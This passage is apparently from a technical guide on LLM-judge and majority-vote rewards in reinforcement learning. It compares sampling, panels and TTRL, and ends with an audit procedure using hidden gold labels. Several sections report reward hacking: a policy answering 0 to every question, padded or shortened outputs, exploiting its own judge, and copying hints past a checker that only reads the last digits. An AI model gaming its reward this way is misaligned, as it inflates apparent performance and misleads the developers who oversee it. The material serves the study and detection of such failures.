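A majority vote usually accepts both answers, so it lowers J on this pair from 0.20 to 0.10. Averaging the judgements keeps the expected difference at 0.20 and reduces the noise around it. The two methods perform about equally well when one answer's acceptance rate is well above one half and the other's is well below.

A developer with access to the judge's probabilities for each score can calculate the average score from a single run. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and another answer a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.45 and 6.55.

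*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's distribution of judgements with its single most likely judgement, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, mainly because of ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately without reasoning, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average identified the better answer about 72% of the time. In the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

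Reasoning before the score often made the average less useful. Among the settings that averaged scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B had the following accuracy:

| | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Without reasoning | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Averaging over a judge's possible scores adds little when the judge reasons first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning committing the judge to one view, which puts nearly all the probability on one score. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities they used as labels to limit the same overconfidence.

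The result is consistent with the large gains that newer judges get from reasoning on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues asked models that had not been trained for extended reasoning for a brief explanation, and read the score after a single chain. They did not test averaging over many chains, which would restore some of the lost spread but use more compute. A developer should therefore compare three options on labelled answers: an average without reasoning, one reasoned verdict, and an average of several reasoned verdicts.

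### Scores or pairs

The best judging format depends on the model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%.

Comparisons need at least two runs, one for each order of the answers. RLAIF, an early method for training on AI preferences, averaged the judgements from both orders. Many developers instead declare a tie when the two runs disagree, which throws away information. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. The two verdicts conflict, but A's average chance is still 65%. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B declare ties, combining the probabilities before picking a verdict raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

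Forcing a judge to choose between two responses can also make them look more different than its scores indicate. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner consistently, although their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. A developer using DPO can drop pairs with such small score differences, as Yuan and colleagues dropped ties.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses averages to make a judge's scores and comparisons more consistent with each other. The judge scores each answer on a 100-point scale, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For comparisons, it adds the probabilities from both orders of the two answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Contradictions within sets of five answers, such as A beating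 B, B beating C and C beating A, fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

The judge's accuracy on comparisons rose much less, from 80.4% to 81.6%, so a judge can become far more consistent while still making nearly as many errors.

A small DPO experiment tested the scoring method in training. Using its scores instead of ordinary 5-point scores raised the win rate of a Llama policy from 20.9% to 24.2% and that of a Qwen policy from 15.1% to 18.8%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Adjusting for response length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, so more than half of the apparent improvement may have come from longer responses.

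### How many samples, and at what temperature

Most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples. Lail and Markham (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of about 1,700 requests. Only one of the four responses was correct. The judge gave the correct response the highest score 71.7% of the time with one score per response, and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight. Averaging three scores achieved about 70% of that gain.

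Much of the improvement came from reducing ties, which counted as errors. Ties occurred on 20.4% of requests with one score per response and 4.5% with eight. Settling every tie by a coin toss between the correct response and one other would have given accuracies of about 82% with one score and 84% with eight.

Averaging several judgements breaks ties, which is useful in GRPO because a group of equal rewards gives no training signal, but it can also add noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so scores of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 2, 5, 5 and 8. If four answers are equally good, the small random differences left after averaging are therefore scaled up as if they were real differences in quality. A developer could avoid this by skipping groups in which the averages differ by no more than the noise between samples.

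More samples may be needed to reproduce a judge's long-run verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 11 samples matched the majority from all 50 with 95% probability on average, and unstable pairs needed 15 samples. But this only measures how well a few samples predict the verdict the judge usually gives, which may be wrong.

Lail and Markham found that temperature made little difference to the accuracy of a single score, which stayed between 71% and 73% at every setting. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points at temperature 0 and by 9.8 at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that, on 30 responses, higher temperatures raised the typical spread of a response's scores from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but the average of five scores ranked the responses equally well at each temperature. A developer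 who plans to average can therefore leave the temperature at 1.

Eight scores from a small judge can be more accurate and cheaper than eight from a large one. With eight scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% accuracy at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 82.7% at 5.1 times that cost. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with a single score by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation company Composo AI, turned extended reasoning off throughout, so the gains may be smaller for a judge that reasons at length.

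### Panels of different models

Repeated samples from one model share its biases, so a developer might instead combine verdicts from different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent those verdicts are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct.

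The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five judges already gave the equivalent of 2.0, and adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is better than its average member (about 67.5%) but almost the same as its best (71.8%). On two other sets of language questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On RewardBench, the panel had 2.0 effective votes and an accuracy of 92.7%, while the best judge reached 95.5%. A panel can protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but gold labels would let the developer find that judge and use it alone.

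An approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows why so few effective votes limit a panel. For a choice between right and wrong,

accuracy of the majority ≈ Φ( (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / N) )

where p is the accuracy of one vote, N is the effective number of votes, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With Kohli's average accuracy of 67.5%, 2.2 effective votes give about 71%, close to the panel's actual result. Nine independent votes would give 87%. Kohli's own simulation of independent judges gave 94%, partly because wrong votes can split when there are three labels.

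Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy against the gold labels raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, while a standard method that estimates the judges' error rates without gold labels lowered it to 70.7%. Weights can change the result only when the judges disagree, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair, so the judges shared many of their mistakes, and a judge that repeats another's mistakes adds little information at any weight.

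Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Reasoning before the verdict raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human labels often varied. But even on the 179 pairs with at least 80% human agreement, the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes.

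### When another model's vote helps

A single vote can change a majority only if the vote is close. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) studied panels of seven votes sampled from GPT-4o-mini on answers to hard mathematics problems, replacing one vote in each panel with a vote from another model. The majority had a one-vote margin in 59 of 570 cases.

A vote from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, raised accuracy in those close cases by 24.2 points and accuracy over all cases by about 2.5 points. One more sample from GPT-4o-mini made no difference. A majority vote of 17 GPT-4o-mini samples was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a single sample.

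Adding another model can also make the result worse. When GPT-4o-mini supplied one vote to a panel of DeepSeek samples, accuracy in close cases fell by 11.2 points. In that test, Shu had marked each answer right or wrong before the vote, which requires gold labels. When the vote was over the answers themselves, the loss was only 0.9 points, which is within the noise.

In a small coding test, a model added to a panel of judges was about as accurate overall as the panel, at 87%, but it was right in only 36% of close cases and lowered the panel's accuracy there. The figures are rough because there were only 14 close cases, but they illustrate why a developer should test a new judge on the answers that divide the existing judges as well as on the whole sample.

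### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between judges provides less assurance than it seems. When all of Kohli's judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. They are all wrong on about one question in 20 million if their errors are independent, one in 2,000 if the errors have an underlying correlation of 0.2, and one in 66 if that correlation is 0.5.

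Disagreement among the sampled answers can be a more useful signal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on financial questions, 34% of inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of consistent ones. But most of the consistent errors remained under a stricter definition of consistency, falling from 7.2% of all cases at a consistency threshold of 0.5 to 5.1% when the model had to give the same answer every time.

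The share of errors that were consistent also varied by task, from 48% on an entry-level professional exam to 83% on calculations from financial tables. These figures are for answers to reworded questions. The spread of a judge's scores may be less informative. In Lail and Markham's tests, it predicted errors only slightly better than chance, at 0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

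### Testing whether more samples are worth buying

A developer can test whether extra judgements would help by running the judge nine times on each answer in a set already labelled right or wrong. If the judge accepts a wrong answer on some runs but not others, the error is at least partly random and averaging can reduce it, but averaging won't remove a consistent bias that leads the judge to accept a wrong answer on nearly every run.

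The same nine runs show how much faster training would be. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, speed depends on J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With averaged verdicts, the expected difference between right and wrong answers is still J, but s is smaller. For a policy that is right 20% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, J/s is:

| How the judge errs | One sample | Average of three | Average of nine |
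|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.14 |
| It has a 90% chance of accepting a quarter of wrong answers, and 10% for the rest | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| It always repeats its verdict | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

In the first two rows, the judge has a 90% chance of accepting each right answer. A perfect judge would score 2.5.

The developer can then compare the gain in speed with the extra compute, using the same rule as for reasoning. In Lail and Markham's work, eight samples took only about five times as much compute as one, because the judge reads the question and response only once. At that rate, three samples take about 2.1 times as much compute as one, and nine take about 5.6 times as much. If judging with one sample takes a quarter of the training compute, three samples must make training at least 1.29 times as fast to make up for the extra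 compute, and nine samples 2.14 times.

For the judge in the first row, three samples are worthwhile because they increase the speed by a factor of 1.43, but nine are not, because they increase it by a factor of only 1.76. For the judge in the second row, neither number of samples is worthwhile. If a judge writes long reasoning, extra samples have to increase the speed even more to be worthwhile, because most of the compute goes to writing the reasoning, which the judge has to repeat for every sample.

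The developer should also read the wrong answers that the judge accepts on almost every run. If many of them share a mistake, such as forgetting discounts, the money is better spent on a reference answer, a more specific rubric or a judge that doesn't make that mistake.

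## Using agreement among the model's own answers as the reward

A developer can also drop the judge and use a majority-vote reward, which rewards the model when its answer matches the one it gives most often to the same question. The model then can't raise its reward by misleading a judge, but it can do so by giving the same answer more often, whether or not it is correct. In most experiments, accuracy rises quickly at first and then falls if training goes on long enough.

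### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version of this method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions of the test itself, without their answers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one and finds the most frequent.
3. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it doesn't.
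4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 answers.

When the same question comes up again, the updated policy votes again, so the label can change during training.

TTRL raised the accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 46.7% to 83.4%. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures Wilson and colleagues quote from the original paper. If TTRL had only taught the model to give its original majority answer every time, single-answer accuracy would have stopped at about 66%. The majority answers used as labels must therefore have improved as the model trained.

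Some of this gain may not come from the votes, since random rewards also raised this model's score. But TTRL also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 48.6% to 63.7%, and models outside the Qwen family usually gain little from random rewards. TTRL helped much less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the other five models in the main comparison gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points. A model that scores 29% is barely better than guessing, so its votes contain little information about the right option.

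Researchers disagree about how close TTRL comes to training with gold labels. Zuo and colleagues report that it approaches the same performance. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap with Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 33.2% on three mathematics tests before training, 51.6% after TTRL and 78.7% after training on the same questions with gold labels. The last figure probably includes some memorised answers, because the model was trained on the answers to the test questions.

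### How agreement turns into certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this reward leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) They start from the usual objective, in which training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where β sets how tightly the reference model holds the policy back, as it does in DPO. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

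With a majority-vote reward, the multiplier is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. If p is the majority answer's share of the responses, one full step changes it to

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose the policy answers the pen question with 21 dollars 40% of the time and with the correct 19 dollars 35% of the time. If β is 1, the odds of 21 start at 0.67, and each step multiplies them by 2.72. Using the policy from each step as the reference for the next gives:

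| | 21 dollars (majority) | 19 dollars (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one step | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After two steps | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After three steps | 93% | 4% | 3% |

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer wins every vote and its share grows at every step. With full steps and a β of 1, the combined share of all other answers eventually shrinks to about 37% of its previous value with each step. Real updates cover only part of a full step, so the change is slower. They call the process *sharpening* because it concentrates probability on an answer the model already preferred.

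The penalty for drifting from the reference model does little to keep the model from converging on the majority answer. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model and β were 1, the share of answers that are 21 would level off at 64%. But developers usually set β much lower, typically at 0.001, where the same formula puts practically all the probability on the majority answer.

As with a judge's repeated verdicts, taking more votes helps only when the policy's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions on which that answer is wrong from those on which a small sample happened to favour a wrong answer. For example, if the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 35% of the time, the wrong answer wins the majority vote about four times in ten with 16 samples,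 three in ten with 64, and three in a hundred with 1,000.

### One question at a time

By itself, the theorem implies that training can't do better than the model's original majority answers, but TTRL did. The theorem covers one question in isolation and assumes that the same answer wins every vote. That assumption fails because training on one question also changes the model's answers to others.

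He and colleagues observed both effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

They also trained separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model grew more certain of its wrong answers but began to get two other problems right. Those two had also flipped from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they may be unusually easy to correct. Still, the result shows that training can improve the answer to one question while making the answer to another worse.

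### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the same small model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold labels. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first did as well as training with gold labels, and sometimes better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed with the gold ones less and less often.

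For this reward and four others, the researchers tried to prevent the decline by varying the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the amount of data per update and the strength of the drift penalty. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but it still occurred under nearly all the settings tested. A run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

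He and colleagues conclude that collapse is probably a fundamental limit of such rewards rather than an engineering problem. The tuning experiments support this for one 1.7-billion-parameter model. Among the other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had more than 80% correct rewards when its run ended. That model might also have collapsed in a longer run, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

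### Rewards for confidence

The other four rewards in these experiments measured the model's confidence in its own text instead of counting votes. They failed in different ways, depending on how they measured it.

One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. The model learned to write very short answers because this product is higher for shorter responses. For example, if every word has a probability of 0.9, halving a 100-word response makes it almost 200 times as probable.

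Two rewards averaged entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words, across the response. Averaging removes the advantage of short responses, but the model learned to pad its responses with repeated text. A phrase that it has already written several times is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average confidence.

The last reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word are from equal. It declined about as slowly as majority vote, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, however, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. On mathematics, it collapsed after only about 200 steps with a model for which majority vote remained stable. He and colleagues tuned each reward separately,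 which may explain the difference.

Confidence rewards are probably riskier than majority-vote rewards because they favour the same style of writing on every question. Wilson and colleagues found a sign of this before training began. The self-certainty update had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the gold update, while the majority-vote update had a similarity of almost exactly 1.

### A model that answered 0 to every question

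Majority vote can also fail suddenly. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, with 16 votes per question. Its accuracy improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as the final answer to every question and received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

Training had changed the model's final answers more than its ability to work out the right ones. Its written reasoning could still reach the correct result. On a question about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

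Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority-voting reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Its answers would always agree, so it would be rewarded without using the question at all. A model that tries to solve each problem would get less reward, because its answers will sometimes differ.

Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra pretraining in mathematics improved when majority vote supplied the reward, although several of the others tolerated many wrong labels well. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the gold labels for up to 70% of questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Those wrong labels stayed fixed during training, and the remaining labels were correct. By contrast, a majority-vote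 label changes with the policy, so the policy can raise its reward by changing the label.

### Why cancelling errors do not prevent collapse

These failures are consistent with the finding of Wilson and colleagues that majority-vote errors largely cancel within a batch, because that finding describes single steps early in training. Their runs lasted 26 steps, while the collapses above took hundreds.

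Small errors that remain after each step can add up. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the majority-vote reward was 9 points higher than true accuracy at the start of training and 15 points higher by step 20. When they trained with gold labels and calculated the majority-vote reward only for comparison, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. So training on the majority-vote reward had begun to widen the gap, even though the updates still pointed in nearly the right direction.

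Errors also cancel only while they differ from question to question, and they no longer do once the model starts to answer 0 everywhere.

The questions GRPO learns from probably also change during training. Questions with a strong, correct majority are likely to be the first on which all the answers agree, after which GRPO learns nothing from them. More of the remaining training signal then comes from questions with divided votes, where the majority is more often wrong. If the policy comes to answer 0 every time, no question provides a signal, so further training can't correct this.

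### Small sets of questions

He and colleagues found one case in which training did not collapse, when the training set was small. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose without a matching rise in accuracy. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

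In 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times in a set of 32 but only about 37 times in a set of 512, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems as isolated facts, while a larger set forces it to change its general behaviour. The model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32, which supports this explanation.

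Training on the small sets did no harm even when the labels were bad. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. Since almost all the labels were wrong, the gain can't have come from learning correct answers. It may be the same kind of gain that Qwen models get from random rewards.

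This helps to explain TTRL's good results, since many of its test sets are small. AIME 2024, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, has only 30 problems. MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but Zuo and colleagues stopped after 10 passes through it. Majority-vote training is therefore better suited to answering a few dozen hard questions than to training a general model on a large collection of unlabelled questions.

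### The collapse step as a measure of the starting model

How long a model lasts before it collapses appears to indicate how much it would gain from training with gold labels. He et al. define the *model collapse step* as the first step at which less than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Across seven models from three families, with settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, it ranged from step 14 to step 195. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from a separate training run with gold labels.

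The collapse step predicted these gains better than *pass@k*, a common measure of whether at least one of k sampled answers is right. It also required less than a fifth as much generated text as running the gold-label training on every model. A developer choosing among several base models could use it as a first test, though the correlation is based on only seven models.

He and colleagues define a correct reward as one that matches the gold reward, so finding the 1% point by that definition requires some gold labels, although they say the test needs none. A developer without labels would have to use an indirect sign of collapse, such as agreement close to 100%, and nobody has shown that this predicts the gains equally well.

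### Remedies that keep the vote

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on a wrong majority answer makes the reward less accurate. The reward is wrong for both the majority answer, which should earn 0, and the right answer, which should earn 1. In the pen example, the reward is wrong for 75% of the answers at the start and 97% after three steps. The reward is therefore least accurate on questions where the policy is most confident of a wrong answer.

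Their remedy, RLER, takes votes from two policies instead of one. Each policy writes eight answers and trains on a different part of the questions, which keeps the two from becoming too similar. The reward depends partly on whether an answer matches the majority of all 16 and partly on how common the answer is, with more weight on matching the majority when the policies agree. When they disagree, the method also trains on fewer majority answers. After training, it merges the two policies into one model.

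Tan and colleagues compared this with other rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The policy's verdicts on its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| How common the answer is | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
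| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Gold labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training with gold labels on single-answer accuracy. Using the majority vote as the reward also improved single-answer accuracy, but it lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers was right from 54.8% to 47.1%. Sharpening would cause this drop, since a policy that keeps repeating one answer loses the right answers it used to give occasionally. RLER lowered the chance by only 2 points.

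The policy did worst when it judged its own answers and ended up less accurate than before training. So when a model is a poor judge, a vote among its own answers can be a better reward than its own judgements.

RLER reduces errors in the vote but does not remove them. When the two policies' majority answer was wrong, choosing answers by disagreement lowered the average error in the reward from 65.5% to 50.5%. The method cannot catch a mistake that both policies make confidently, because it relies on their disagreement.

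Other remedies change how the votes become a reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label throws away information about the other answers, and uses the whole distribution instead. This has to be done carefully, because rewarding each answer by how common it is also uses the whole distribution, and in the table above it did much worse than a plain majority vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. These two changes should help when votes are divided, but not when a large majority of the policy's answers are the same wrong answer.

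Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions that produce very few different answers, and count confident answers more heavily in the vote. One version of their method raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 51.6% to 53.3%. This gain is small compared with the remaining gap to gold labels, which achieved 78.7% in the same tests.

Zhang and colleagues use the reasoning as well as the final answer to set the reward. At each point in the reasoning, their method checks whether the model already considers its eventual answer more likely than the answers its other attempts reached. Right answers tend to become the most likely early and stay that way. Trained with this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it scored when trained with gold labels. The method should penalise a response that works out 68.4 and then answers 0, as long as some other attempt ends in 68.4.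 Once every attempt ends in 0, the method has no other answer to compare it with.

### Changing the model or adding a check

A developer can also strengthen the model before training it on majority votes. Rahman and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, whose instruction-tuned version did not improve with majority-vote training, and trained the base model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, majority-vote training produced substantial gains. The gains disappeared when they fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions. They think the reasoning mattered because it taught the model to reach answers that follow from its working. This preparation requires a lot of extra training, and the method still depends on outside labels because the worked solutions had verified answers.

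Another option is to check the answers that win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to test popular answers, so that a common mistake can lose its majority. If the check is easy enough, the model may be able to do it without a tool. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding one is hard.

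Two small Qwen models became more accurate at Countdown when rewarded by their own judgements of their answers than when trained with an entropy reward. Their judgements became less accurate around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting the judge, and then recovered. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both. Countdown is also close to an ideal case for this method, so the result is probably weak evidence about questions whose answers are hard to check.

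### Consistency without an answer key

Moral questions usually have no answer key, so developers may treat consistency as a sign of good judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether the two improve together. Their reward came from the policy's verdicts on its own arguments rather than from a vote, but consistency was one of the main outcomes they measured after training.

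One study used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, with a logic solver confirming that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties in each. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of a given ethical theory. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and its preferences became the reward. When the two orders gave different winners, the pair counted as a tie.

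The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When it chose the same winner in both orders, it agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of pairs. After training, the researchers tested the policy on moral questions from other sources:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
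| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became much more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. It was about as likely as before to side with the person telling the story, more likely to accept a questionable framing, and 3.1 points less accurate on fables (interval 1.5 to 4.8). It also used words such as "must" and "should" far more often, which the reward had favoured. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the question because that is the easiest way to reach one.

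Training made the model's own answers more stable but made it a less consistent judge of arguments. It failed to settle on a winner for 47.3% of the human-written argument pairs, up from 33.5% before training. Its accuracy stayed the same on the pairs it could settle both before and after.

The study tested one small model, with one run per setting and no separate judge, so it can't show whether self-judgement caused the problem or whether any reward for good arguments would also have caused it. It does show that a developer who tracked only consistency would have missed a fall in accuracy.

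### Signs of trouble

Several warning signs appeared in these experiments, some of which a developer can detect without gold labels.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Needs gold labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy levels off | Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, around step 125 | Yes |
| The reward rises faster than accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base, within 20 steps | Yes |
| Entropy falls faster than it does with gold labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote | Only for the comparison run |
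| Responses become very short, or long and repetitive | Rewards for probability and for low entropy | No |
| Unrelated questions get the same answer | Qwen2.5-3B on science questions | No |

Signs that can be checked without labels can indicate that training is going wrong, but they don't prove it. Agreement also rises when training goes well, because a model that learns the right answers gives them more consistently. In the runs Yang and colleagues compared, agreement also rose when training used gold labels, though more slowly. Entropy normally falls as a model improves, but in the majority-vote run of Wilson and colleagues it rose sharply after step 15. In that run, the share of responses from which a program could extract an answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat.

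The most reliable way to detect a decline in accuracy is to test the model at regular intervals on a few hundred labelled questions outside the training set. The developer can then keep the version from before the decline. Without labels, the developer should at least stop training when nearly all the answers to most questions agree, because the training signal then comes mainly from the questions with the least reliable votes.

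## Auditing a training run for errors that judge and model share

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the policy makes and the judge accepts. Training rewards such errors, so the policy makes them more often. The judge's pass rate then rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. To find these errors, a developer needs gold labels from outside the training loop.

### Why the training log is not enough

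Models with very different accuracies can have the same pass rate, as the pass-rate correction showed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that an auditor can't determine accuracy from the rest of the training log either, even if the log is complete. The rewards are the same whether or not the accepted answers are right, so every update, probability and gradient in the log is the same too.

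The proof assumes that the developer has only the log to tell which accepted answers are right. A developer who sees a model answer 0 to every question also has knowledge from outside the log.

In a small experiment, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so a model that copied the hint got full reward for a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

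The model had learned to copy the hint before GRPO began, because the researchers had included such answers in its fine-tuning examples. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on how common the accepted errors were at the start. When they made up half of the accepted answers, accuracy fell throughout. At 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so an early rise in accuracy doesn't rule out a later decline.

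### The hidden-label audit

The audit repeats the earlier measurement of the judge throughout the run, with gold labels that neither the judge nor the policy ever sees:

1. Set aside questions with gold labels, and keep them out of the training set.
2. Before training and at every check, have the current policy answer these questions and the judge assess the answers, both set up as in training.
3. Keep the labels out of both models' prompts, and don't use them to choose training data.
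4. Compare the pass rate, true accuracy, TPR, FPR and J with their values before training.

The most direct measure of inflation is the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy. Write *a* for accuracy. As before, the pass rate is *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR, and subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

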